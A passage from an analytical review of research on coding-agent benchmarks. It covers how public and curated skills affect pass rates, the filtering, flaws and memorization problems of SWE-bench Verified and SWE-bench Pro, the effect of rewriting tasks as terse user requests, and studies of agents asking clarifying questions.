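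*SkillFlow* (Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos, 2025) got somewhat better results from search. The paper, since updated with SkillsBench results, mixed the curated skills into a collection of about 35,000 public ones and tested two weaker models on 65 tasks. GPT-5-mini passed 9.2% of the time without skills, 16.4% with skills found by search and 19.5% with the curated skills supplied directly. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 6.7%, 17.4% and 30.3%. The paper's headline figure is that GPT-5-mini with search reaches 84.1% of its pass rate with the curated skills, but this includes successes that need no skill. Counting only the improvement over using no skills, search kept 70% of the benefit for GPT-5-mini and 45% for Haiku. In the matching condition from Liu and colleagues, Kimi kept 68%, Qwen 56% and Claude Opus 30%.

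Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos also tried a skill search service from the software company Vercel. The service's index doesn't contain the curated skills, and GPT-5-mini passed 9.7% of the time with it, practically the same as with no skills. The benefit of skills also nearly disappeared in the last step of the experiment by Liu and colleagues, when only public skills were available.

### Rewriting the skills that the search finds

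Agents can recover part of the loss by rewriting the skills they retrieve. In the most effective method that Liu and colleagues tested, the agent reads the task and the retrieved skills, attempts a solution, judges which advice helped and writes a new set of skills for the task, all without seeing the benchmark's tests. When the collection included the curated skills, this method raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen's from 26.7% to 30.8%. Kimi's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, possibly because it misjudged which skills were useful.

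Without the curated skills, refinement did much less. Claude's pass rate fell by 0.5 points, while Qwen's rose by 1.8 and Kimi's by 3.3. Liu and colleagues had another model rate how well the retrieved skills covered each task, from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.83 to 4.01 with the curated skills in the collection and from 3.31 to 3.49 without them. They argue that refinement amplifies useful content already in the skills and can't supply what is missing. That seems broadly right, although it doesn't explain why Kimi did worse with the better material.

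Task-specific refinement also takes a lot of compute, because it requires a full attempt at every task. A method that takes less compute improves each skill in advance, using invented test requests and no knowledge of the real task. Its results were inconsistent. Claude gained 1.9 points when the collection included the curated skills and lost 1.0 when it didn't, while Qwen lost 0.5 with them and gained 4.9 without them.

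Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that nobody designed with skills in mind.

| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 57.7% | 46.6% | 44.7% |
| Public skills | 61.4% | 50.6% | 44.2% |
| Public skills after task-specific refinement | 65.5% | 56.2% | 49.1% |

Before refining its skills, the agent had already attempted the task once and could write down what it learned. The agent without skills had no earlier attempt, so some of Claude's 7.8-point gain after refinement may come from the extra attempt and not from the public skills. Without refinement, the average gain across the three models is 2.4 points. Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos found no gain on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5-mini, which passed 34.8% of the time without skills and 31.8% with them, even though it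 used a retrieved skill on 70% of the tasks.

### Starting from the skill instead of the task

Public skills might look useless on SkillsBench only because people wrote them for other jobs. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, avoided this problem by choosing the skills first. They paired each of 98 public software engineering skills with a real code repository. A language model then read each skill and wrote ten requirements that exercise it, under instructions not to reveal the skill's methods. Each requirement lists the files to create or change and the acceptance criteria. They then prompted a model to turn those criteria into tests.

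Each of four combinations of model and harness attempted all 980 requirements, once with the skill and once without it, which gives 3,920 pairs of runs. The prompt invoked the skill by name, so the agent didn't have to find or recognize it. Scoring was more lenient than in SkillsBench because each run's score was the share of tests it passed, rather than a single pass or fail.

The agents scored 76.6% on average without skills and 76.9% with them. An earlier, smaller version of *SWE-Skills-Bench* found much the same. Its 49 skills produced an average gain of 1.2%, and 39 of them produced no improvement.

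Scores were identical with and without the skill in 69% of the pairs. In nearly half of those, both runs passed every test, so the skill couldn't raise the score. In the rest, both runs failed some tests, so the skill could have raised the score but didn't. The two scores differed by at least 50 points in 240 pairs, but gains and losses were about equally common and largely cancelled out.

To judge individual skills, Han and colleagues averaged each requirement's difference across the four combinations and ran a sign-flip test on the ten results. If a skill has no effect, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test goes through all 1,024 ways to assign the signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. If fewer than 5% do, the skill counts as helpful or harmful. Four skills were helpful, two were harmful, and the other 92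 had no detectable effect.

Some of those 92 skills may still be useful, because ten requirements can reveal only large or very consistent effects. But a 5% threshold would flag up to about five skills by chance even if all 98 were useless, so some of the six may not have a real effect. The largest gain (17.7 points) and the largest loss (17.0 points) are the most convincing, because each went in the same direction in all four combinations of model and harness.

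The largest gain came from a skill about Viper, a library that programs use to read their settings. The average score across all ten requirements rose from 59.6% to 77.3%. In one requirement, the agent has to write a settings loader in which explicit overrides take priority over environment variables, which take priority over a file. Without the skill, the agent wrote its own fragile file reader and passed 26.7% of the tests. With the skill, it used Viper and passed 93.3%. Across all ten requirements, every run with the skill used Viper, compared with only 20 of 40 runs without it.

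Part of that gain may come from how the tests were made. A model derived the requirements from a skill about Viper, so they probably suit a solution built on Viper. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may favor particular implementations. Still, many of the homemade loaders had real faults, such as code that didn't compile or settings with the wrong order of priority.

A skill containing templates for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code, shows how a relevant skill can do harm. It had no significant effect overall, but it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by an average of 22.8 points. One requirement asks for four workflow files in a folder called "ci". Without the skill, the agent put them there and passed all 16 tests. The skill includes a template for this kind of file, but the template's first line gives a different location, the folder from which GitHub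 normally runs workflows. With the skill, the agent copied that location along with the template, and 14 of the 16 tests failed. The same thing happened on two other requirements, and these three account for the whole drop.

A person could easily fix the mistake, so the drop from 100% to 12.5% exaggerates how bad the work was, but the agent still clearly failed to follow the user's instructions. Han and colleagues found 118 pairs in which the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points. In 39 of those pairs, the tests reported the output as missing or misplaced only in the run with the skill.

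A skill's value also depends on what the agent would have done anyway. One skill about the testing tool Vitest raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41.3 points because it led the agent to install the project's dependencies and run the tests. Without the skill, the agent installed them for only four of the ten requirements. The other three combinations of model and harness already installed them nearly every time and didn't benefit consistently.

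When the same model was run in a different harness, 40 of the 98 skills changed from a gain to a loss, or the reverse. Han and colleagues see the same dependence here, but this evidence is weaker. If most of the true effects are close to zero and each condition has one run per requirement, chance alone will reverse many of the signs.

### Relevant skills and useful skills

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for similar damage among public skills that resemble the curated ones in SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench. They collected 125 cases in which an agent failed a task with one skill but passed it with no skill or a different one. In 86 cases, the agent did part of the work wrongly or left it out after following a relevant skill. In one spreadsheet task, it had to give net exports as a percentage of GDP but didn't multiply by 100. Another 24 cases involved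 output in the wrong place, and 13 involved a mismatched software environment. Only two arose because the skill didn't apply to the task.

The number of irrelevant skills is low partly because Dong and colleagues kept only skills whose names and descriptions closely matched the curated ones. They also selected cases where something had gone wrong, so the counts show how skills do harm, but not how often. Pass rates also don't measure efficiency. In 182 other cases, the agent succeeded, but the skill more than doubled its running time or its use of tokens (the units of text a model processes), most often through excessive steps such as repeated checking.

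Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, compared public skills directly with the benchmark's own. They used the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill, to avoid having to combine several. For each task, they searched 37,596 public skills and had a language model read the instructions of the 50 best matches and rank them. They then gave the agent one of the top five and explicitly asked it to use that skill. Each model had three runs for each combination of task and skill.

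| Model and harness | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Most relevant public skill | Average of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the benchmark's skill added 10.1 points and the most relevant public skill added 4.8. Public skills provided about half the benefit, though that fraction is very rough because there were only 23 tasks. The average also combines quite different results, since Qwen hardly benefited from the benchmark's skill and did slightly worse with the public one.

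This result is more encouraging than the one from Liu and colleagues, possibly for several reasons. The agents were explicitly asked to use the skill, so they couldn't lose the benefit by failing to open it. The ranking model read the instructions of all 50 candidates, and every skill had at least 100 downloads. The models and tasks also differed. The two experiments don't show how much each factor contributed.

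The skill ranked most relevant to a task was not always the most useful. One SkillsBench task involves laboratory results with inconsistent units. The top-ranked public skill was a medical unit converter, which works only if the user already knows the values' units. The agent still had to identify the units from plausible ranges for the human body, clean up the number formats and remove incomplete records. The second-ranked skill, for cleaning clinical data, covered much more of this work.

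Cheng and colleagues therefore tried ranking the same five candidates by how many of the task's operations each one supports. A model breaks the task into basic operations and labels the skill's support for each as full, partial, absent or in conflict with the task. With F operations fully supported, P partially supported and C in conflict, out of N in total, the score is

$$\frac{F + 0.5P - C}{N}$$

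Choosing the highest-scoring skill raised the pass rates to 46.4% for GPT-5.5, 44.9% for DeepSeek and 20.3% for Qwen. Together, the three models succeeded in 77 of 207 runs, compared with 67 with the original first choices and 78 with the benchmark's own skills. This suggests that public collections often contain a skill about as good as the curated one, and that much of the difficulty is in choosing it. But the improvement is only ten more successes, and Cheng and colleagues developed the method after seeing results on the same tasks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

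### Opening a skill and following it

Even a well-chosen skill helps only if the agent opens it and follows it. In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured these two steps separately on 177 tasks, each built around one of 79 real skills. "Trigger" records whether the agent opened the skill. "Compliance" is the weighted share of the skill's required steps the agent carried out, and "boundary" is the weighted share of its prohibitions the agent respected. The overall score is zero if the agent never opens the skill. Otherwise, it is 0.7 times compliance plus 0.3 times boundary.

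The best of 16 combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, scored 0.613. It opened the right skill in 97% of runs, but its compliance in those runs was 0.625, so its weakness was in following the procedure. Other models mostly failed earlier, by not opening the skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code opened it in only 32% of runs, although its compliance in those runs was nearly as high as GPT-5.5's. In Codex, it opened the skill twice as often.

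These results suggest that some of the loss Liu and colleagues measured may not apply to newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 opened a curated skill in 62% of their runs, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 opened the right one in 94–97% of runs in the same harness, though on different tasks. When Han, Xu and colleagues added distractors, the main drop came as the number of skills rose from one to ten, especially for weaker models, and going to 30 made little further difference. Agents that missed the right skill usually opened none at all. However, these distractors were chosen at random, so they were easier to dismiss than the ones Liu and colleagues found by searching for each task.

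Getting agents to notice skills more often won't solve the problem if they follow them only halfway. Han, Xu and colleagues took 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill and compared each with a run by the same model on the same task without any skills. Runs that scored below about 0.5 for skill use did worse than the matching runs without skills, and runs that scored higher did better. The researchers think an agent that starts a prescribed procedure and abandons it does worse than it would have with its own approach. The causation could also run the other way, because an agent that gets into trouble for some other reason will skip steps too.

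Cheng and colleagues describe a case that supports the first explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved an exam-scheduling task in all three runs without skills. With the curated skills, which recommend a demanding optimization method, it ran out of time in all three. In one of those runs, it set up the optimization incorrectly and spent its remaining time debugging. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same skills. In one run it also had trouble with the recommended method, but switched to a simpler one that the task allowed.

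The compliance scores probably understate how well agents follow ordinary skills. Han, Xu and colleagues started with 105,586 public skills and looked for ones with checkable rules that a strong model wouldn't follow on its own. They then dropped every requirement a strong model met without seeing the skill. This filtering suits a test of whether agents follow skills, but it leaves only the rules that agents are most likely to break.

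### How far the results carry over to ordinary use

The drop from 14.7 points to almost nothing in the experiment by Liu and colleagues is a rate effect, because the tasks stayed the same and only the guidance changed. But the tasks came from SkillsBench, whose reviewers had kept them partly because a particular skill helped. A public collection is not especially likely to contain a substitute for that skill, so public skills may cover everyday work better than they cover SkillsBench. The coverage ratings support this somewhat, since the public skills that agents found averaged 4.0 on Terminal-Bench and 3.4 on SkillsBench. But the lift on Terminal-Bench without refinement was still small.

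Every task in SWE-Skills-Bench comes from the skill itself, so poor matching can't easily explain its near-zero result. This is the strongest evidence that typical public skills add little, at least in software engineering. But in both versions of SkillsBench, curated skills helped less in software engineering than they did on average, so the result can't be extended to fields such as natural science, where they helped much more.

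The detailed requirements in SWE-Skills-Bench probably also reduce the lift from skills. A developer's real request might be a sentence or two, and a skill could then supply the conventions and edge cases that the request leaves out. The benchmark's requirements already include many of them. Han, Zhang and colleagues note that their requirements test a skill's claimed functions and don't follow the natural distribution of engineering requests.

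None of the collections is a random sample of public skills. Liu and colleagues filtered by license and formatting. Cheng and colleagues cut 124,425 records to 37,596, mostly by requiring 100 downloads and English text. Han, Zhang and colleagues picked six categories from a marketplace and left out skills for subjective work. The download requirement probably removed many of the worst skills, so an agent searching an unfiltered site might do worse.

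Users, however, don't pick skills at random. All three studies give the same weight to a skill that thousands of people rely on and one that hardly anyone has tried. If popular skills are better, the typical user gets better guidance than the typical skill provides. Weighting the results by downloads would help, although people download many skills they never use.

The collections also leave out the skills that companies write and keep private. A company that writes down its procedure for a recurring job and tests it on that job is in a much closer position to SkillsBench's contributors than to an agent searching a public website. For that company, the 16-point lift may be a better guide than the results with public skills, provided its skills are as good and its requests as clear as the benchmark's.

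## SWE-bench Verified: filtering for clear tasks, then rewriting them as users would

The experiments with skills changed the guidance but not the wording of the tasks. In practice, users word tasks themselves and often leave out information. The effect of wording is easiest to study in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from 2023, because OpenAI removed the tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests, and other researchers later rewrote many of the clear tasks to resemble what programmers type.

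### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Someone who finds a bug in a project or wants a new feature can write a report called an issue. A developer with a solution then submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

SWE-bench is built from merged pull requests in 12 open-source Python projects. Each pull request resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and each became a task. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. It doesn't see the developer's fix or the tests.

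OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests, both of which the agent's solution must pass. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in place, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else.

This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that the agent can't read. In an example from OpenAI, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they are missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting, so the tests require a warning about its removal in the developers' exact words, and an agent that made the setting work instead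 would fail.

### The 2024 filter

OpenAI had 93 experienced Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the highest of the three ratings on each scale and dropped the task if either was 2 or more, or if any reviewer had flagged another major problem.

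A single reviewer could therefore remove a task. OpenAI chose this rule to be confident in the remaining tasks, and acknowledges that the rule probably removed some good ones. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of good tasks, for instance, three independent reviewers would remove 27% of them.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Altogether, the filter removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the roughly 540 left, OpenAI created the 500-task SWE-bench Verified by keeping as many of the longer tasks as possible and choosing the rest at random. With the best open-source harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

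The score doubled because the mix of tasks changed, while the model and each individual task stayed the same. Part of the increase corrects an unfairly low score, since nobody can guess the exact words of an unseen warning, and failing to do so isn't evidence of weak programming. But vague requests can be handled in ordinary work, because the person who sent one can answer a question or accept any reasonable solution. Removing them makes the benchmark's tasks clearer than the requests that agents receive.

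The published figures don't show how much of the increase came from each effect, because the two problems mostly occurred together. The two shares add up to 99.4%, yet the filter removed only 68.3% of tasks, so at least 31.1% must have had both problems. At most 7.2% of tasks had a vague description but fair tests. This overlap makes sense because when a description allows several solutions, a test that accepts only one of them is unfair.

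GPT-4o's two scores give a rough idea of how hard the removed tasks were. If it solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that OpenAI kept, those account for 10.5 points of its original 16%. The other 5.5 points came from the 68.3% that OpenAI removed, so it solved about 8% of those, which means they were much harder for it but not all impossible. This estimate assumes that the reviewed tasks were typical of SWE-bench and that the final 500 were typical of those kept.

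OpenAI also checked whether the filter had just kept the easy tasks, using reviewers' estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need for each fix. Success rose even among tasks with similar time estimates, most clearly in the two shortest time ranges, which contain the most tasks. This is good evidence that the filter did more than select quick fixes, since that alone would have left success within each range unchanged. But the check can't distinguish the effect of removing impossible tasks from that of removing vague but feasible ones. Reviewers estimated the time as if nothing were wrong with the task, so removing either kind would raise success within a time range.

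The filter removed most of the longer tasks. Of the reviewed tasks, 377 (about 22%) were estimated to take more than an hour, and only 45 of those made it into the final set. That is roughly 12%, compared with 37% of the shorter tasks. This is probably because a larger change involves more decisions, so the issue is more likely to leave out something the tests depend on.

### Small bugs in familiar projects

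*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that nearly half of the 500 tasks left after filtering come from one project, the web framework Django, and more than 80% come from just five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The paper cites an Amazon analysis that found 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and only 9% are feature requests.

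Most of the fixes are also small. Reviewers estimated that 39% of the tasks would take less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. The developers' own fixes changed an average of five lines in the first group and 14 in the second. The time estimates may be too low. When the evaluation organization METR had engineers fix four of the bugs estimated at under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

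Brand and Denain trace this narrowness to how the benchmark was built. Each task had to come from a merged pull request that also changed the tests, which favors small, isolated bugs. OpenAI's reviewers then removed issues without a clear scope, including some that an engineer with more context might have solved.

Some of the remaining issues suggest a fix. Other researchers have criticized this as leaking the solution, but Brand and Denain answer that many projects ask for suggested fixes in their issue templates. That is a fair defense for an agent that handles formal bug reports, but it is less convincing if the score is supposed to predict how an agent will respond to a programmer typing into a chat window.

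### The 2026 audit

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test for new models. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found.

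OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. The largest group, 35.5%, had tests that enforced details of one particular solution. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams that show the types programmers declare in their code. The tests import "get_annotation", a function the developer created for the fix. This name isn't in the issue, so an agent could produce correct diagrams and still fail.

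Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning they checked for things that weren't in the description. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, a single pull request had fixed three issues with the same function. The task description includes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Brand and Denain estimated an error rate of only 5–10% for the whole set. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve and found 14 invalid. OpenAI's audit covered more tasks and used more reviewers, so its higher figure is probably the better estimate.

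A flaw rate like this matters more as models improve. A model that scores 33% fails about 334 tasks, so 82 flawed tasks are a minority of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, and flawed tasks could make up most of them.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its benchmark score. One of them requires a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

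To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details from some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have leaked them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The test shows that the models remembered some tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

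Memorization helps most on the unfair tasks because it supplies details missing from their descriptions. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

SWE-bench's tests can also be too lenient. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the patches (proposed code changes) that passed on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect. With the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0% in one harness, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 77.4% to 65.4% in another. Passing the tests also doesn't establish that a project's maintainers would merge the patch.

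### SWE-bench Pro and other replacements

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider set of repositories. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Of those, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

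OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* settles on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Many of the problems also appear in SWE-bench Verified, including overly strict tests and requirements missing from the description. With 30% of tasks broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The best pass rate is 80.3%, so at least 10 points of it must come from broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that miss incomplete fixes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

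SWE-bench Pro had unfair tests even though its builders had tried to prevent them. They had people add requirements to the task descriptions, and optionally the names and inputs of the functions that the tests use. This reduces guesswork but can also give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) illustrates this with a task that requires a new function to choose a computer's language settings. A minimal hint gives the function's name, location and inputs. A fuller hint, in the style of SWE-bench Pro, is 13 times as long and also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise.

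Minimal hints seem to work nearly as well as fuller ones. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks when the hints covered only names shared between the solution and the tests, an average of 1.2 per task. With hints covering an average of 4.8 to 17.2 names per task, it solved at most 72.5%. The experiment had only one run per task, so the three-point gap could be noise.

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope with incomplete descriptions. It uses GitHub issues as originally written and separately lists the requirements that an agent has to work out, an average of 4.5 per task. In one task, a program wrongly strips spaces when it imports tab-separated files. The issue doesn't mention that comma-separated files should keep their current behavior, but a careful engineer would avoid changing it. Expecting an agent to work this out is much fairer than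 expecting it to guess a function name that nobody has mentioned.

Eighteen combinations of model and harness solved an average of 31.5% of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that missing an unstated requirement was the most common main cause of failure. They derived these requirements partly from the developers' fixes, so some may reflect a developer's preference more than a user's need. The 31.5% isn't directly comparable with scores on SWE-bench Pro, because the models and harnesses differ and the tasks are new and don't overlap with those in earlier benchmarks.

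Even this benchmark is heavily filtered. Zhou and colleagues started with more than 2,000 issues and kept 163. They dropped about half at the first step, which kept only bug fixes and new features whose tests directly check the requested behavior. Most of the other issues they dropped had software environments that wouldn't run or tests that gave unstable results.

### Rewriting issues as user requests

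Researchers can estimate the effect of clear descriptions by keeping the code and tests the same and giving the agent only what a typical user would write. An earlier paper, *Saving SWE-Bench*, rewrote issues using patterns from developers' chats with agents, but it changed several features of the text at once. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) changed the information and the writing style separately, so its results show which one matters.

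They started with SWE-chat, a public dataset of more than 6,000 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They kept the 718 opening messages that a person had written and that asked for a specific programming task. A language model then labeled the content and style of these messages and of 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

For bug fixes, the labels were the problem, the desired behavior, the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment, and anything else, such as links or dates. For feature requests, they were the requested feature, the motivation, and anything else. In 88% of the real messages, users gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with a few details from the "anything else" category. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. The real messages were also mostly casual (87%), while the benchmark descriptions were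 mostly formal (94%).

A model sorted the sentences of each task description into these categories without changing the wording. Kim and colleagues could then drop whole categories and have the model rephrase the remaining text in a casual style, keeping code, error messages and file names intact. They used only tasks whose descriptions contained every category, which left 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests after quality checks. In the main test, about three quarters of the rewritten requests contain only the problem or feature and the rest also include extra details, matching the proportions in the real messages.

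Seven models attempted both versions of every task three times, in the same simple harness.

| Model | Bug fixes, original | Bug fixes, rewritten | Features, original | Features, rewritten | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.4% | 49.0% | 48.3% | 42.9% | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% | 44.4% | 43.0% | 38.8% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 54.5% | 45.1% | 42.2% | 36.2% | −7.7 |
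| Qwen3.7 Plus | 54.7% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 41.4% | −6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 33.2% | −5.4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54.9% | 47.2% | 43.2% | 40.7% | −5.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.5% | 35.2% | 27.7% | 24.9% | −4.0 |

Scores fell by an average of 6.4 points, or about 14% of each model's original score. The average fall was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of bug fixes, so the larger figure is more relevant to interpreting its scores.

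The fall came almost entirely from lost information. When Kim and colleagues rephrased the text casually but kept all the information, success on bug fixes didn't change on average. Success on feature requests fell by 1.8 points, and none of the differences for individual models was statistically significant.

Success also depended on which information was removed. Removing the extras, the software environment and the steps to reproduce a bug lowered success by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behavior then lowered it by another 8.0 points, and the loss was similar for all four models in this part of the study. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered success by 3.4 points on average, but the loss was significant for only one of the four models. Only 5% of real users stated the desired behavior or the motivation, so adding a sentence with that information could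 help many users.

The 6.4 points may be larger or smaller than the gap in ordinary use, because the experiment has biases in both directions. It may exaggerate the gap because the original descriptions were unusually complete, which left more to remove. The tests also stayed the same, and removing the desired behavior from a description while still testing for it recreates the unfair tasks that OpenAI removed in 2024. A real user might have been happy with some of the solutions that failed.

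Other features of the experiment probably make the gap look smaller. If a model remembers the original fix, it can fill in what the request leaves out. The remaining sentences also come from someone who wrote a thorough report, and a hurried user might describe the same bug less precisely. But Kim and colleagues didn't test the strongest models available at the time, which may be better at inferring what a user wants.

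The rewritten requests can be long. They average 1,417 characters, close to the 1,427 in real messages, while the averages for established benchmarks range from 1,672 to 2,776. A few long messages with pasted code or logs may be raising the average for real users. Shortening a description is a poor way to imitate a user unless it removes the details a user would omit.

### Letting the agent ask

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) tested how much clarifying questions help agents that are given vague requests. GPT-5 removed randomly chosen kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behavior, from SWE-bench Verified issues. A separate model then wrote questions about the reduced issue, and a simulated user answered them from the full issue. The agent, a mid-sized open model called Seed OSS 36B, started work on the code only after this exchange.

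| What the agent received | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Thinned issue only | 22.4% | – |
| Thinned issue and answers to GPT-5 nano's questions | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Thinned issue and answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Thinned issue and answers to questions from Clariti, a small model trained for this | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue | 41.6% | – |

GPT-5's questions recovered 13.2 of the 19.2 points lost, or 69%, and Clariti's recovered 75%. The paper reports 88% for Clariti, but like the headline figure in *SkillFlow*, that number also counts successes that needed no help. With 250 tasks, the difference in recovery between GPT-5 and Clariti is too small to mean much, though Clariti asked fewer questions.

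The 19.2-point loss is three times the one in *RealSWE*, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed information at random, without trying to match what users leave out, so the figure isn't an estimate of the loss on real requests. They often removed the error, and their analysis suggests that this lowered performance the most. Kim and colleagues always kept the description of the failure, which may be why they found information about the desired behavior so valuable, while Vijayvargiya and colleagues ranked it lower.

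The simulated user was also more patient and better informed than many real ones. Even so, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions could be answered with new information from the full issue. The rest asked for something the issue didn't contain or the agent already knew. A real user would have to read and answer every question.

The agents in this experiment didn't have to decide whether to ask questions, a decision agents often get wrong. An earlier experiment, *Ambig-SWE* (2025), mixed full and thinned issues and told agents that they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the thinned issues, and this rate fell to 18% when the prompt stressed that questions were essential. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, regardless of the prompt.

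*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) started all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a brief request and let the agent talk to a simulated user at any time. GPT-5 solved 47.5% of the tasks in a standard harness and 58.0% in one that made it list the details it didn't know and ask about them. The smaller GPT-5 mini rose from 34.3% to 58.8%. Only the harness changed for each model, so part of the loss from vague requests is probably avoidable without a better model.

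In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) modified SWE-bench Pro tasks so that each had three to five gaps or contradictions that an agent discovers only as it works. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the missing information, but 9.4% when it had to ask for it.

Much of that fall comes from how Trinh and colleagues built and selected the tasks. They kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking, so they selected on the outcome. An agent also has to resolve every gap to pass, so one that resolved each of four gaps 80% of the time would pass at most 41% of tasks (0.8⁴). Many real requests leave out details that an agent can find in the code or guess correctly, and the selection rule excludes those cases.

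## Project maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench

A clearer request helps an agent pass SWE-bench's tests, but a maintainer who reads the patch may still ask for improvements. Choosing tasks that tests could grade also made passing those tests the benchmark's definition of success.

*Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark of how easy agents' code is to maintain, gives a small example of what tests can miss. Agents had to extend a function that adds two numbers so that it also worked for other types of number. Some pasted in a separate copy of the function for every type. This code passes all the tests, because they check only the sums, but a programmer who later changes the function will have to change every copy.

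METR has twice had people review patches that tests had already graded. Any gap between the test results and the reviewers' judgments is a rate effect, because the tasks and patches are the same and only the grading method differs.

### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks came from METR's trial of how AI tools affect experienced developers' productivity, and had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then reviewed patches for 15 of the 18 tasks, one per task, and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

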